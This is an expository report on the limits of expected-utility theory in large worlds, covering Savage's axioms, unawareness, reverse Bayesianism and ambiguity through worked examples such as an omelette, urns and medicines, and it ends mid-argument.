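# Limits of expected-utility reasoning in large worlds

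## What does expected-utility theory say, and where did Savage think it applied?

Expected-utility theory is the standard account, in economics, statistics and much of philosophy, of how a rational agent chooses when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. The agent assigns a probability to each way things might turn out and a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome. To find an act's expected utility, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the products. According to the theory, a rational agent chooses an act with the highest expected utility.

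The idea goes back to the eighteenth century, when mathematicians noticed that prudent people do not always maximise expected money. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli imagined a pauper with a lottery ticket that is equally likely to pay 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket is worth 10,000 ducats on average, yet the pauper could reasonably sell it for 9,000. Bernoulli proposed averaging how much the money is worth to its owner instead of the amount of money. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived this proposal from axioms for an agent who already knows the probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, derived the probabilities from axioms as well.

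Savage also thought that nobody could apply the theory to the whole of life at once, and that in practice people have to define "small worlds" and apply it there. Theorists still disagree about what happens to the theory when a problem is too large for this approach, and about whether more rational agents would avoid the difficulty.

### Acts, states and outcomes

Savage used "the world" for whatever a person is uncertain about, which may be one egg, a dozen eggs, or the entire history of the universe. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. If all that matters about an egg is whether it is rotten, one egg has two states and a dozen eggs have 2¹², or 4,096. An event is a set of states, so the event that exactly one egg in the dozen is rotten contains twelve states. An outcome (he wrote "consequence") is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function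 that assigns an outcome to every state, so two acts with the same outcome in every state count as one act.

Savage uses the example of making an omelette. Someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and you offer to finish the cooking. A sixth egg lies beside the bowl, and you must use it or waste it. You can break it straight into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away unbroken.

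| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break into saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelette |

Savage anticipated two objections that the table is too simple. The first is that you may not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelette. He replied that the world then has four states, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question. The second is that you may also want to decide what to do about breakfast if the omelette fails. In that case, he said, "break into bowl" should be replaced by several fuller plans, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". This turns a series of decisions over time into a single choice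 of plan, made now. Both repairs work, but they make the table bigger. The added size hardly matters in this example, though it will matter a good deal later in this report.

### Utility when the probabilities are known

Von Neumann and Morgenstern began with lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a known probability for each. They stated axioms for an agent's preferences among lotteries, and textbooks now usually list four of these axioms.

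- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, then some gamble between L and N is exactly as good, in its eyes, as M.
- Independence: if the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers "L with probability p, otherwise N" to "M with probability p, otherwise N", whatever N may be and for any p above zero.

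Expected-utility theory depends most on the independence axiom. Suppose you prefer an omelette to porridge, and I offer you two arrangements that depend on a coin toss. Both give you toast if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, the first gives you an omelette and the second gives you porridge. You should prefer the first, because the two differ only when the coin lands heads, and in that case you get the breakfast you like better. People often violate the axiom in experiments, even though it sounds plausible, and several rival theories weaken it.

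The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them, in the sense that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The main steps of the proof, for the simple case in which there is a best outcome and a worst one, also explain what a utility is. Give the best outcome the number 1 and the worst the number 0. By continuity, for any outcome x in between there is some probability at which the agent is indifferent between having x for certain and gambling on the best outcome against the worst. Let u(x) be that probability. By independence, the agent can replace every outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble and be neither better nor worse off in its own eyes. (The step assumes that it cares only about overall probabilities and is indifferent to how many draws produce them.) Once it has made all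 the replacements, only the best and worst outcomes remain, and the probability of the best is

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

which is the expected utility of the lottery. The agent wants this probability to be as high as possible.

Savage put no numbers on his omelette example, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose a six-egg omelette with nothing to wash has utility 1, a six-egg omelette with a saucer to wash has utility 0.95, and a ruined breakfast has utility 0. The value 0.95 means that the cook is indifferent between the omelette with a saucer to wash and a gamble with a 95 per cent chance of the omelette with nothing to wash and a 5 per cent chance of a ruined breakfast. If the cook thinks the sixth egg is good with probability 0.9, the expected utilities are as follows.

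| Act | Utility if good | Utility if rotten | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90 |
| Break into saucer | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.925 |
| Throw away | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.66 |

The saucer has the highest expected utility, by a small margin. If the egg is good with probability p, the bowl has expected utility p and the saucer has 0.70 + 0.25p. These are equal at p ≈ 0.933, so a cook who is more confident than that should break the egg straight into the bowl. Throwing the egg away has expected utility 0.75 − 0.10p, which is the highest of the three only when p is below about 0.143.

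The choice of 0 and 1 as end points is arbitrary. If we multiply every utility in the table by ten and add three, the expected utilities become 12, 12.25 and 9.6, and the acts stay in the same order. If we instead square every utility, the six outcomes keep their order from best to worst, but the bowl's expected utility stays at 0.90 while the saucer's falls to about 0.86, so the theory now recommends the bowl. The utilities therefore represent more than a ranking of outcomes. The gaps between them reflect how much risk the agent will accept to move from one outcome to another. The agent's preferences fix the utility function except for its zero and its unit.

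### Probability from preference

In a casino, the equipment determines the probabilities. Nothing similar determines a probability such as 0.9 for an egg being good, so Savage set out to recover such numbers from a person's own choices. Suppose someone has a brown egg and a white one, and we offer her a dollar if she picks one that turns out to be good. We also promise to replace both eggs afterwards with two of guaranteed quality, so that she has no stake in the eggs themselves. If she picks the brown egg, she considers it more likely to be good than the white one. Probability in this sense is personal, so another person with the same eggs may choose differently without any error in reasoning.

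Savage needed seven postulates about preferences among acts to get from such comparisons to numbers. One requires the preferences to be complete and transitive. Another rests on what he called the sure-thing principle, which he illustrated with a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew that the Republican was going to win, and he would also buy if he knew that the Democrat was, so he should buy now without knowing the result. Formally, if two acts yield the same outcomes whenever an event B does not occur, the preference between them must depend only on what they yield when B occurs. This restates the idea behind the independence axiom for an agent who has no probabilities yet.

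A further postulate requires preferences between outcomes to stay the same whatever the state. It seems to fail when a woman who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket for a picnic prefers the suit, then changes her mind on learning that the picnic will be nowhere near water. Savage answered that the outcomes are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while everyone else swims, rather than owning a suit. Her ranking of those outcomes does not depend on where the picnic takes place. I find this answer convincing, but it requires whoever sets up the problem to describe each outcome so fully that nothing about the state could still change its value.

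The remaining postulates are less contentious or more technical:

- The event on which a person would rather stake a prize does not depend on the prize.
- The person is not indifferent among all outcomes.
- The states divide into pieces so small that changing an act's outcome on any one of them leaves a strict preference standing. A long enough series of coin tosses will do the dividing.
- If a person would not prefer an act to any of the outcomes that a second act might yield, she does not prefer it to the second act itself, and the same holds with the preferences reversed.

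An agent who satisfies all seven of Savage's postulates behaves as if it assigned one probability to each event and a utility to each outcome, and always chose the act with the highest expected utility. The postulates determine the probabilities uniquely. Savage derived the utilities using von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument, almost unchanged.

### Consistency, accuracy and welfare

Both theorems derive numbers from preferences. A theorist can describe any agent that satisfies the axioms as maximising an expectation, even if the agent never calculates one. Savage knew that people often violate his postulates, and he had little interest in them as psychology. He wanted them mainly for checking his own decisions. Whenever he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt as uncomfortable as if he had contradicted himself, and on reflection he found that he no longer held at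 least one of the three preferences.

Checking a person's opinions for consistency can reveal a conflict but doesn't determine how to resolve it. One of Savage's examples is a person who considers all 32 results of tossing a coin five times equally probable. She also thinks four or five heads in the five tosses more probable than heads on both of the first two. These opinions are inconsistent, since the first makes the probabilities 6/32 and 8/32. Most of us would keep the judgement that the 32 results are equally likely and drop the other. The theory doesn't require this, and there are infinitely many other ways to restore consistency. Savage considered this a shortcoming, though he added that logic has the same one, since it rules out contradictory beliefs without determining which to give up.

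Consistency also does not make an agent's probabilities accurate. Suppose a cook is 99 per cent sure that each egg is good. For him the bowl has expected utility 0.99 and the saucer about 0.95, so he uses the bowl every morning. If half the eggs from his shop are rotten, the bowl gives him an average utility of 0.50, while the saucer would have given him 0.825. He may satisfy every postulate throughout, but he lacks knowledge about eggs, which no theorem about the coherence of his preferences can provide. Savage distinguished his theory, as a code of consistency for the person who uses it, from scientific theories that predict the world around that person. How an agent should arrive at good probabilities is a separate and harder problem.

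Utility in Savage's sense, and in that of von Neumann and Morgenstern, only represents choices under risk, and it is a mistake to read it as a measure of well-being. The word has older meanings. Bernoulli used it for something like the real worth of money to its owner, and economists long used it for well-being with no reference to risk. Alfred Marshall, for instance, noted that a poor man walks through rain that sends a rich man into a cab, and took this as a sign of the diminishing value of money. Savage thought this interpretation added nothing to the observation that rich people pay more than poor people to avoid discomfort. Two cooks might enjoy their breakfasts equally and still assign the saucer different utilities, one 0.95 and the other 0.99, because the second is more afraid of ruining the meal.

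Utility can also depend on more than the agent's own welfare. Savage's list of what may enter an outcome includes health, money, the well-being of others and the will of God. A mother who ruins her health nursing a child may be maximising her expected utility while her own welfare falls. Savage called reusing the old economic word "utility" a tactical mistake, but expected it to do no lasting harm. That looks optimistic, since people confuse utility with welfare whenever they add up utilities across people and call the total their welfare.

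### Two proverbs

If a chain of decisions is really one choice of a plan, nothing in the formal theory limits how much of a person's life the plan covers. Savage expressed this idea with the proverb "Look before you leap". He noted that, taken to its extreme, it would require a person to consider every possible policy for the rest of her life, in full detail and against every possible state of the world, and choose one today. He called this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is far beyond human powers, not because she might later regret the plan. He thought the same of planning a picnic or playing a game of chess in this way.

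Savage contrasted this with another proverb, "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". In his reading, people who follow it restrict their attention to a world small enough for them to look before they leap. The omelette example is such a world, since it leaves out the guests, the price of eggs and the chance of a kitchen fire. Savage could give no general rule for choosing small worlds and suspected that none exists, though he thought that people have plenty of practice at it and largely agree in their choices. He was also troubled by whether a conclusion reached in a small world would still hold in the larger one it was taken from.

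In *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, the game theorist Ken Binmore (2007) used the proverbs to define small and large worlds. A world is small if you can always look before you leap, and large if it contains bridges that you cannot cross before you come to them. Bayesian decision theory is the modern name for Savage's approach together with its rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. Binmore argued that it is valid only in small worlds and that large worlds need something else.

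Binmore's distinction is useful, but he draws it more firmly than Savage does in the text Binmore cites. Savage used "utterly ridiculous", and "preposterous" in the next paragraph, to describe planning a whole life in every detail. In the same sentence as "preposterous", he insisted that looking before leaping was still the proper subject of his theory. He even held that taking the larger of two worlds as one's model does no harm in principle, though he doubted that anyone could carry the analysis through. I find no claim in these passages that a different standard of rationality applies in large worlds.

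In the abstract of another version of his paper, *Making decisions in large worlds*, Binmore also claims that the second half of Savage's book was an attempt at a theory for large worlds. Savage's text partly supports this. He introduced his later chapters by conceding that the theory of the earlier ones was too idealised for immediate use and would need compromises. Several of those chapters deal with the minimax rule, which tells an agent to choose the act whose worst possible loss is smallest and requires no probabilities for the states. But in the preface to the 1972 edition, Savage described the second half as an attempt to use personal probability to justify the working methods of statisticians who define probability as long-run frequency. He admitted with some embarrassment that he had found no justification for one method after another. So Savage acknowledged a practical limit to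 his theory, but the demand for a second theory beyond that limit comes from Binmore.

### Four ways for a problem to be large

A large world in Savage's sense is one whose states, acts and outcomes nobody can survey in full before choosing. Some of the states may never have occurred to the agent, and Savage had only this difficulty in mind. Expected-utility reasoning also runs into trouble in problems that are large in other ways, even when someone could list every state.

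One such respect is the number of people whose welfare is at stake. A health minister may know exactly what each of two vaccination programmes would do for every citizen and still need a way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. The theorems do not provide one, because they give each person a utility scale with its own arbitrary zero and unit. A sum across people has no meaning until someone adds a rule for matching the scales. Even with such a rule, the sum may give strange results when the population is vast or infinite.

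A problem can also be large because the agent must reason about its own reasoning. In the omelette example, whether the egg is good or rotten doesn't depend on what the cook is thinking. In other problems, the relevant facts include what the agent is about to choose, or what another player has concluded about the agent. Savage came close to this problem when he considered treating calculation as an act, whose time and effort a person should weigh before undertaking it. He thought this more realistic than his own assumption that thinking takes no time or effort, but he suspected that any attempt to formalise it would lead to an endless regress, and he didn't pursue it.

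When gains and losses compound over time, expected wealth can grow even as ruin becomes almost certain. Suppose a gambler stakes everything he owns, round after round, on a bet that doubles his money with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses it all. His expected wealth grows by 20 per cent a round. After twenty rounds it is about 38 times what he started with, but his chance of having any money left is roughly 1 in 27,000.

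## Can expected utility be maximised when the possible states cannot be listed?

Savage's omelette table needs a probability for each column, an outcome in every cell, and enough columns to cover every possibility. Any of these can be missing. Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, calls these gaps ambiguity, option uncertainty and state space uncertainty. Under ambiguity, the cook knows that the egg is either good or rotten but can't settle on one probability for each. Under option uncertainty, she may know that the egg is rotten and still not know what will happen if she breaks it into the bowl. Under state space uncertainty, the egg may be in a state she never considered, such as hard-boiled.

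Savage's method of adding columns to the decision table deals with option uncertainty as long as the cook can list what might happen. If she can't, the table will still be missing columns. Most refinements of expected utility try to deal with ambiguity, which can remain even when no column is missing. The rest of this section is about missing columns.

In economics, unawareness means failing to conceive of a possibility, which differs from giving it a probability of zero. Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that someone who gives an event zero probability is certain it won't happen and would bet her entire wealth against it. A cook who has never thought of boiled eggs can't take either side of such a bet, though she may still suspect that she has overlooked something.

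Omitting a state can change the decision before any probabilities are assigned. If the cook leaves out the "rotten" column, breaking the egg into the bowl is the best act in every state she has listed, so she never considers the saucer. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, describe this as a general hazard. A list that is too short can make a sensible act look dominated, meaning that some other act is at least as good in every state and better in some, while a list that is too long can keep a pointless act in contention. They add that decision theory does not explain how to decide which states are possible. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) acknowledges the same gap for scientific theories that nobody has yet conceived.

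Collecting evidence doesn't by itself add the missing states, because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the states already listed. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) concludes from this that updating alone can't give a learner a new concept, but that a broader Bayesian theory could include another process that adds hypotheses.

### Building a prior from imagined evidence

Binmore attributes to Savage a procedure for choosing a prior. If it worked, nothing would need to be added later. The agent imagines every possible course of events and asks what she would believe after each one. These judgements will probably conflict, so she revises the ones she is least confident in until they are all consistent. She can then work out the single prior that yields all of them by Bayes' rule.

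Suppose a cook is about to open two eggs from the same box and thinks that each has a 0.9 chance of being good. She also thinks that the second would have a 0.95 chance of being good if the first were good, and a 0.30 chance if the first were rotten. These judgements conflict, because the last two imply that the second egg's overall chance of being good is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885, not 0.9. She has seldom seen a rotten egg, so she trusts the 0.30 least and raises it to 0.45, which removes the conflict. Her prior now gives a probability of 0.855 to both eggs being good, 0.045 to only the first being good, 0.045 to only the second being good, and 0.055 to both being rotten.

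| | Second egg good | Second egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| First egg good | 0.855 | 0.045 |
| First egg rotten | 0.045 | 0.055 |

Textbooks usually start with the prior and derive the later beliefs from it, but in Binmore's account the agent imagines the later beliefs first, and Bayes' rule is a bookkeeping device that saves the agent from remembering them all. Savage recommended removing inconsistencies from one's opinions, but the survey of all future evidence is Binmore's reconstruction. Such a survey is demanding, since even a dozen eggs opened in order can produce 4,095 different bodies of evidence that leave at least one egg to judge.

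Suppose that the first egg turns out to be hard-boiled. To apply Bayes' rule, the cook would divide the probability that the first egg is boiled and the second good by the probability that the first is boiled. Her prior contains neither number. She has also lost her reason for following the rule. She could stand by 0.45 after finding a rotten egg because she had already considered what that would imply, but she has never considered what finding a boiled one would imply. Perhaps someone has been moving eggs between boxes, in which case she should also reconsider how likely the others are to be rotten. Binmore argues that changing her mind would be irrational if she had examined everything in advance, but since she hadn't, she would be foolish not to think again.

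### When the small world has the wrong probabilities

Savage also worried about a problem that can arise even when the small world seems to be in good order. He regarded a small world as a coarse version of a larger "grand world", with each small-world state grouping together many grand-world states. A small-world outcome, such as winning a car, is itself a gamble in the grand world, because the car's value to the winner depends on the price of fuel, her health and much else.

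Savage called a small world a pseudo-microcosm if it satisfies his seven postulates on its own. He called it a microcosm if its probabilities and utilities also agree with those of the grand world. A pseudo-microcosm's probabilities may differ from the grand world's, but Savage proved that its utilities always agree, which he found somewhat surprising.

Here is an illustrative case. A person thinks that rain tomorrow has probability 1/2. Her small world contains two prizes, an umbrella and nothing. Once everything in the grand world has had its effect, the umbrella adds 3 units of utility if it rains and 1 if it stays dry. She could stake the umbrella on various events:

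- An umbrella for certain is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2.
- An umbrella only if it rains is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5.
- An umbrella only if a spinner, unconnected with the weather, stops on the winning three-quarters of its dial is worth ¾ × 2 = 1.5.

She is indifferent between the last two, so anyone who looks only at the small world will conclude that she gives rain a probability of 3/4. Savage's general formula for the small-world probability Q of an event B is

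Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g given B) / E(h − g),

where P is the grand-world probability, E is the grand-world expectation, and h − g is the extra utility of the better prize over the worse one. In the umbrella case this is ½ × 3/2, or 3/4.

The postulates don't reveal the error. One of them requires the person to rank the prizes in the same order in every state, and she does, since she prefers an umbrella to nothing in any weather, though by how much depends on the weather. The probability of 3/4 ranks bets on umbrellas correctly within the small world, but it can mislead her when she uses it elsewhere. Suppose a ticket costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it rains, and a dollar matters to her equally in wet and dry weather. Using 3/4, she values the ticket at 75 cents and buys it, though it is worth only 50 cents by her grand-world probability.

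The two probabilities agree if the average difference in value between the prizes is the same in every small-world state. Savage thought that ordinary lotteries meet this condition, because the numbers drawn normally don't affect what a car is worth to the winner. He considered the chance of making the error remote, but he couldn't find a practical test for it and called this "ground for caution". Unawareness makes such a test even harder, because the value of an umbrella in the rain is an average over details that the agent may never have considered.

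### Revising the list

A Bayesian can reply that every method of choosing leaves most of the world out. Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, uses this reply against Conviction Narrative Theory, the theory that people facing deep uncertainty choose by using stories they find convincing. He accuses its supporters of a double standard because they fault probabilistic theories for failing on grand-world problems but don't hold their own theory to the same test. The reply is a fair defence against a rival theory, but it gives an expected-utility maximiser no guidance on the states she has left out.

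A more constructive reply is to treat the list as provisional. The agent uses the best list she has, maximises expected utility, and rebuilds the model when something surprises her. Scientists work roughly this way, and so did Savage when he added columns to the omelette table. But between revisions the agent gives "something else" a probability of zero, so its utility makes no difference to her choice. This is hard to defend if events have often surprised her. In the basic model of *Unintended Consequences* (2026), which concerns learning about causes and effects, an agent may repeatedly abandon her beliefs and still act each time as if the truth must be among the models she is now considering. She can't correct this by giving the missing models a little probability, because she would have to know which ones they were.

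Revising the list also requires new probabilities. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that a person who becomes aware of new possibilities should keep the relative probabilities of the old ones. If π₀ stands for her probabilities before the discovery and π₁ for those after it, then

π₁(E)/π₁(F) = π₀(E)/π₀(F)

for any events E and F that she already had in mind and thought possible. The name fits because ordinary updating removes states and keeps the ratios among those that remain, while here the agent adds states and keeps the ratios among those she had.

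The proposal is intuitive, since merely thinking of a boiled egg gives the cook no obvious reason to change how she compares fresh eggs with rotten ones. Karni and Vierø derived it from axioms about choice, including the axiom that a person's ranking of lotteries doesn't depend on which acts she is aware of. Schipper reports that he and a colleague tested this assumption in an experiment and couldn't reject it, though their subjects became aware only of extra outcomes in lotteries. Karni and Vierø's theory covers several kinds of discovery. A new outcome adds states to the list, a new act splits each existing state according to what the act would lead to there, and a new link between a known act and a known outcome makes possible an event that the person had ruled out.

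Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how much probability the new state should get. If the cook thinks a fresh egg is nine times as likely as a rotten one, she may move to 0.81 fresh, 0.09 rotten and 0.10 boiled, or to 0.45, 0.05 and 0.50, since both keep the nine-to-one ratio. Reserving some probability for the unknown in advance narrows the choice but still leaves more than one option. In an example of Schipper's, an agent draws balls from an urn and gives red a probability of 1/2, blue 1/4 and "new colour" 1/4. When she finds a green ball, she can keep her probabilities for red and blue and divide the reserved quarter between green and colours she has still not seen, but the rule doesn't determine how much of it green should get.

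An agent may also have reason to change the old ratios. Schipper asks why she should keep them after learning that the list behind them was defective. Suppose the cook tests her eggs in water and finds that one in ten floats. She believes that only rotten eggs float, so she assigns 0.9 to fresh and 0.1 to rotten. Then she realises that an egg could also be stale but edible, and would float too. She should take the probability of "stale" from "rotten" alone, perhaps ending with 0.9 for fresh, 0.05 for stale and 0.05 for rotten. The ratio of fresh to rotten has risen from 9 to 18, although she hasn't tested another egg.

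A defender can reply that the cook should go back to her opinions from before the water test, add "stale" without changing the ratios between her old probabilities, and then update on the test again. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) provides a framework for this kind of answer by separating the growth of awareness from ordinary updating on evidence. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relax the original theory in another way, by letting a discovery rule out states that once seemed possible. The defender's reply works for the eggs, but it requires the cook to remember all her evidence and to know what she would have believed without it.

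Schipper's own answer is to let the agent doubt her prior. For example, she might give weight 0.99 to even odds between two possibilities and weight 0.01 to odds of two to one. She adopts the prior with the greatest weight, so she starts with even odds. A discovery then allows a hundred ways of extending the even odds, which split their weight equally and get 0.0099 each. There is only one way of extending the two-to-one odds, and it keeps the full 0.01, so she now adopts those odds instead. The example shows that a slight doubt can upset reverse Bayesianism, but it depends on her picking a single prior. If she averaged the priors by weight, the possibility favoured by the two-to-one odds would have a probability of about 0.502 both before and after the discovery.

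Other people can also raise an agent's awareness for reasons of their own. A builder hoping for better terms may mention a costly problem that the client had never heard of. The client also learns something from the builder's choice to mention it, so simply adding the problem to the old list would be naive. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) handles this by keeping the old probability ratios only among the possibilities that the newly informed party can't rule out.

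### A probability for "something else"

An agent who expects surprises can add a catch-all state to her list. To maximise expected utility, she then needs a probability for that state and a utility for each act in that state.

Past discoveries offer the best source for the probability. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, draws on methods that statisticians developed for estimating how many species remain undiscovered. An agent can't give a probability to a particular species that she has never conceived of, but she can give one to the event that her next find will be new. Suppose that she has made T finds of k different kinds. Under one well-known rule, the probability that the next find will be new is

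(αk + θ)/(T + θ),

and the probability that it will be of a known kind that has turned up n times is (n − α)/(T + θ). The number θ reflects how strongly she expected novelty at the start, and α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reflects how far past novelties make her expect more. When α = 0 and θ = 1, the rule is the one that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838.

If a collector has picked up ten shells of four kinds, De Morgan's rule gives a probability of 1/11, or about 0.09, that the next shell will be of a new kind. With α = 0.5 and θ still 1, the probability is 3/11, or about 0.27. If the next shell is new, the probability that the following one will also be new rises to about 0.29. If the next shell is familiar, that probability falls to 0.25. In general, a discovery makes further discoveries more probable whenever α is greater than the current probability of novelty.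 The rule also satisfies reverse Bayesianism, because finding a new kind does not change the ratios between the probabilities of the old kinds.

This is the strongest case for giving the unknown a probability, because the number responds sensibly to experience. But the same ten shells support both 0.09 and 0.27. Schipper shows how to recover α and θ from a person's choices, but this reveals only what she expects, not whether she is right to expect it. The rule also assumes that the order of finds carries no information, as when a person samples repeatedly in much the same way. That assumption suits shells on a beach better than the side effects of a new kind of medicine. A doctor would have to decide whether to count every medicine ever approved or only similar ones, and the choice could change the probability a great deal.

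### A utility for "something else"

Someone can estimate the probability of an unforeseen outcome well and still not know whether that outcome will be welcome. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) extended their theory to cover this problem. They consider two medicines for the same complaint, one long in use and the other newly approved. Each may succeed, fail, or have some effect that nobody has thought of, so there are nine possible states.

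| Medicine | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ | s₈ | s₉ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | success | failure | success | failure | unknown | unknown | success | failure | unknown |
| New | success | success | failure | failure | success | failure | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Karni and Vierø infer utilities from choices, so they allow only bets that someone could settle. Nobody can deliver "the unknown outcome" in s₁ to s₄, where nothing new turns up, but in s₅ to s₉ a person can deliver whatever has turned up. If the agent's preferences over such bets satisfy Karni and Vierø's axioms, their theory gives her a utility for the unknown, which is low if she fears it and high if it excites her.

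The choice between the medicines may depend entirely on the utility assigned to an unforeseen outcome. Suppose that success has utility 1, failure has utility 0 and an unforeseen outcome has utility v. The old medicine succeeds with probability 0.70 and has an unforeseen outcome with probability 0.01. The new one succeeds with probability 0.75 and has an unforeseen outcome with probability 0.10. The expected utilities are 0.70 + 0.01v for the old medicine and 0.75 + 0.10v for the new one, so the new medicine is better when v is above about −0.56. A patient with v = 0 should take the new medicine, and one with v = −1 should take the old one.

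Both patients may satisfy every axiom, and the theory doesn't help either of them decide whether her fear is reasonable. It also gives every surprise the same value v, whether it is a mild rash or death and whether it comes from the old medicine or the new one. As Schipper notes, Vierø has since allowed for different unknowns, but each then needs its own number. In some problems the agent can avoid the question. In *Unintended Consequences*, the appeal of a novel outcome affects the agent's choice only when the known prospects are poor. But that won't help a patient who fears what a medicine with good known prospects might do to her.

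Dominitz and Manski propose setting bounds on how acts compare in the catch-all state. They give each state a weight between 0 and 1 for how far it belongs on the list. These weights needn't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities. Suppose the new medicine leads by 0.05 in weighted welfare across the listed states, and the catch-all has weight 0.1. If the old medicine would be better in the catch-all by between 0.2 and 2 units, its weighted advantage there is between 0.02 and 0.2. The new medicine's lead of 0.05 falls inside that range, so Dominitz and Manski conclude that maximising weighted welfare can't rank the two medicines. The agent needs some further rule to choose between them.

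If the patient could defend a lower bound of 0.6, the old medicine's weighted advantage would be at least 0.06, and she should take it. Dominitz and Manski use this kind of reasoning to interpret the precautionary principle, which favours well-understood options over those that could bring nasty surprises. They apply it to climate policy, where warming might exceed every model's forecast and cutting emissions aggressively may be the safer option. But the argument works only if the agent can defend some limits on what would happen in an unknown state, and Dominitz and Manski concede that an agent may struggle even to give that state a weight.

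## Do the main refinements of expected utility work in large worlds?

Most refinements of expected utility don't change the list of states. Some deal with ambiguity by replacing the single prior with a set of priors. Others keep one prior but give a gamble's worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities. Both kinds began as responses to simple choices that many people find natural but that are inconsistent with maximising expected utility.

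### Ellsberg's urn

An urn contains ten red balls and twenty others that are each black or white, but you don't know how many are black. Someone draws a ball at random, and you win a prize if your ticket covers its colour. Daniel Ellsberg predicted in 1961 that most people would prefer a ticket for red to one for black, but would prefer a ticket for "black or white" to one for "red or white".

No prior can produce both preferences. Let R, B and W be the probabilities of red, black and white. Preferring the red ticket to the black one requires R > B. Preferring "black or white" to "red or white" requires B + W > R + W, and so B > R. A different utility function won't help, because the only outcomes are winning and losing.

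Ellsberg's explanation was that people dislike ambiguity. You know that red wins with probability 1/3 and "black or white" with probability 2/3, but for the other tickets you know only a range. White and black each have a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3, because there may be anywhere from zero to twenty balls of either color.

Under the maxmin rule, an agent calculates each act's expected utility under every prior she takes seriously, then chooses the act whose lowest expected utility is highest. For a lottery ticket with utility 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, the lowest expected utility is the lower probability of winning. Another rule values the ticket at the average of its lower and upper probabilities of winning.

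| Ticket | Lower probability | Upper probability | Maxmin value | Average of the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Black or white | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or white | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The maxmin rule yields Ellsberg's pattern, while an agent who averages the bounds is indifferent in both choices. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that covers both cases. It gives the upper probability weight h and the lower one weight 1 − h. The black ticket is then worth 2h/3 and "red or white" is worth 1/3 + 2h/3, so Ellsberg's pattern appears whenever h is below 1/2.

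A maxmin agent whose set of priors includes every possible urn is extremely cautious. She would prefer a ticket that pays a dollar if the ball is red to one that pays a thousand dollars if it is black, because there might be no black balls. She can avoid this by leaving out priors she finds far-fetched. If she is sure that between eight and twelve balls are black, a ticket on black is worth 8/30 of its prize to her, and a ticket on "red or white" is worth 18/30. She still has Ellsberg's preferences, but she now prefers the thousand-dollar ticket. The maxmin rule doesn't determine which priors to leave out, so she still needs a way to choose a good set of priors, just as an expected-utility maximizer needs a way to choose a good prior.

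Drechsler argues that aversion to ambiguity is rationally permissible when the ambiguity is objective. She defines objective ambiguity by adding to Savage's framework an outside ranking of how likely events are. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, had replied to Ellsberg in 1961 that a person can often get rid of the ambiguity. Someone who may bet on either black or white can toss a coin to choose between them, and then wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains, the same as with red. This works well for people who can pick their colour, but doesn't help someone who can bet only on black.

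### Averaging the bounds

*A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* (Binmore 2015) proposes a rule for events to which an agent can't give a probability. The rule keeps every probability she already has and adds as little as possible. An event is "measured" if she has given it a probability. The lower probability of any other event is the probability of the largest measured event inside it, and its upper probability is the probability of the smallest measured event containing it. In the urn, red and "not red" are measured. White contains neither and lies inside "not red", so its bounds are again 0 and 2/3.

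In Binmore's main example, a blind anthropologist from Mars sits at a roulette table where people bet only on low or high numbers, and she comes to give each a probability of 1/2. Then a new player starts to bet on odd and even, a distinction she has never considered. Her old probabilities imply only that the probability of odd is between 0 and 1, and that of "odd and low" is between 0 and 1/2. If she weights the bounds equally, she values a bet on odd at 1/2 and a bet on "odd and low" at 1/4. She can therefore choose sensibly before she has watched enough spins to form new probabilities.

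Binmore argues that equal weights are the only rational ones, using coin tosses whose role can be illustrated with the urn. Suppose one fair coin decides whether you win if the ball is black, and another decides if it isn't. You seem to have an even chance. But the method gives bounds of 1/3 and 2/3:

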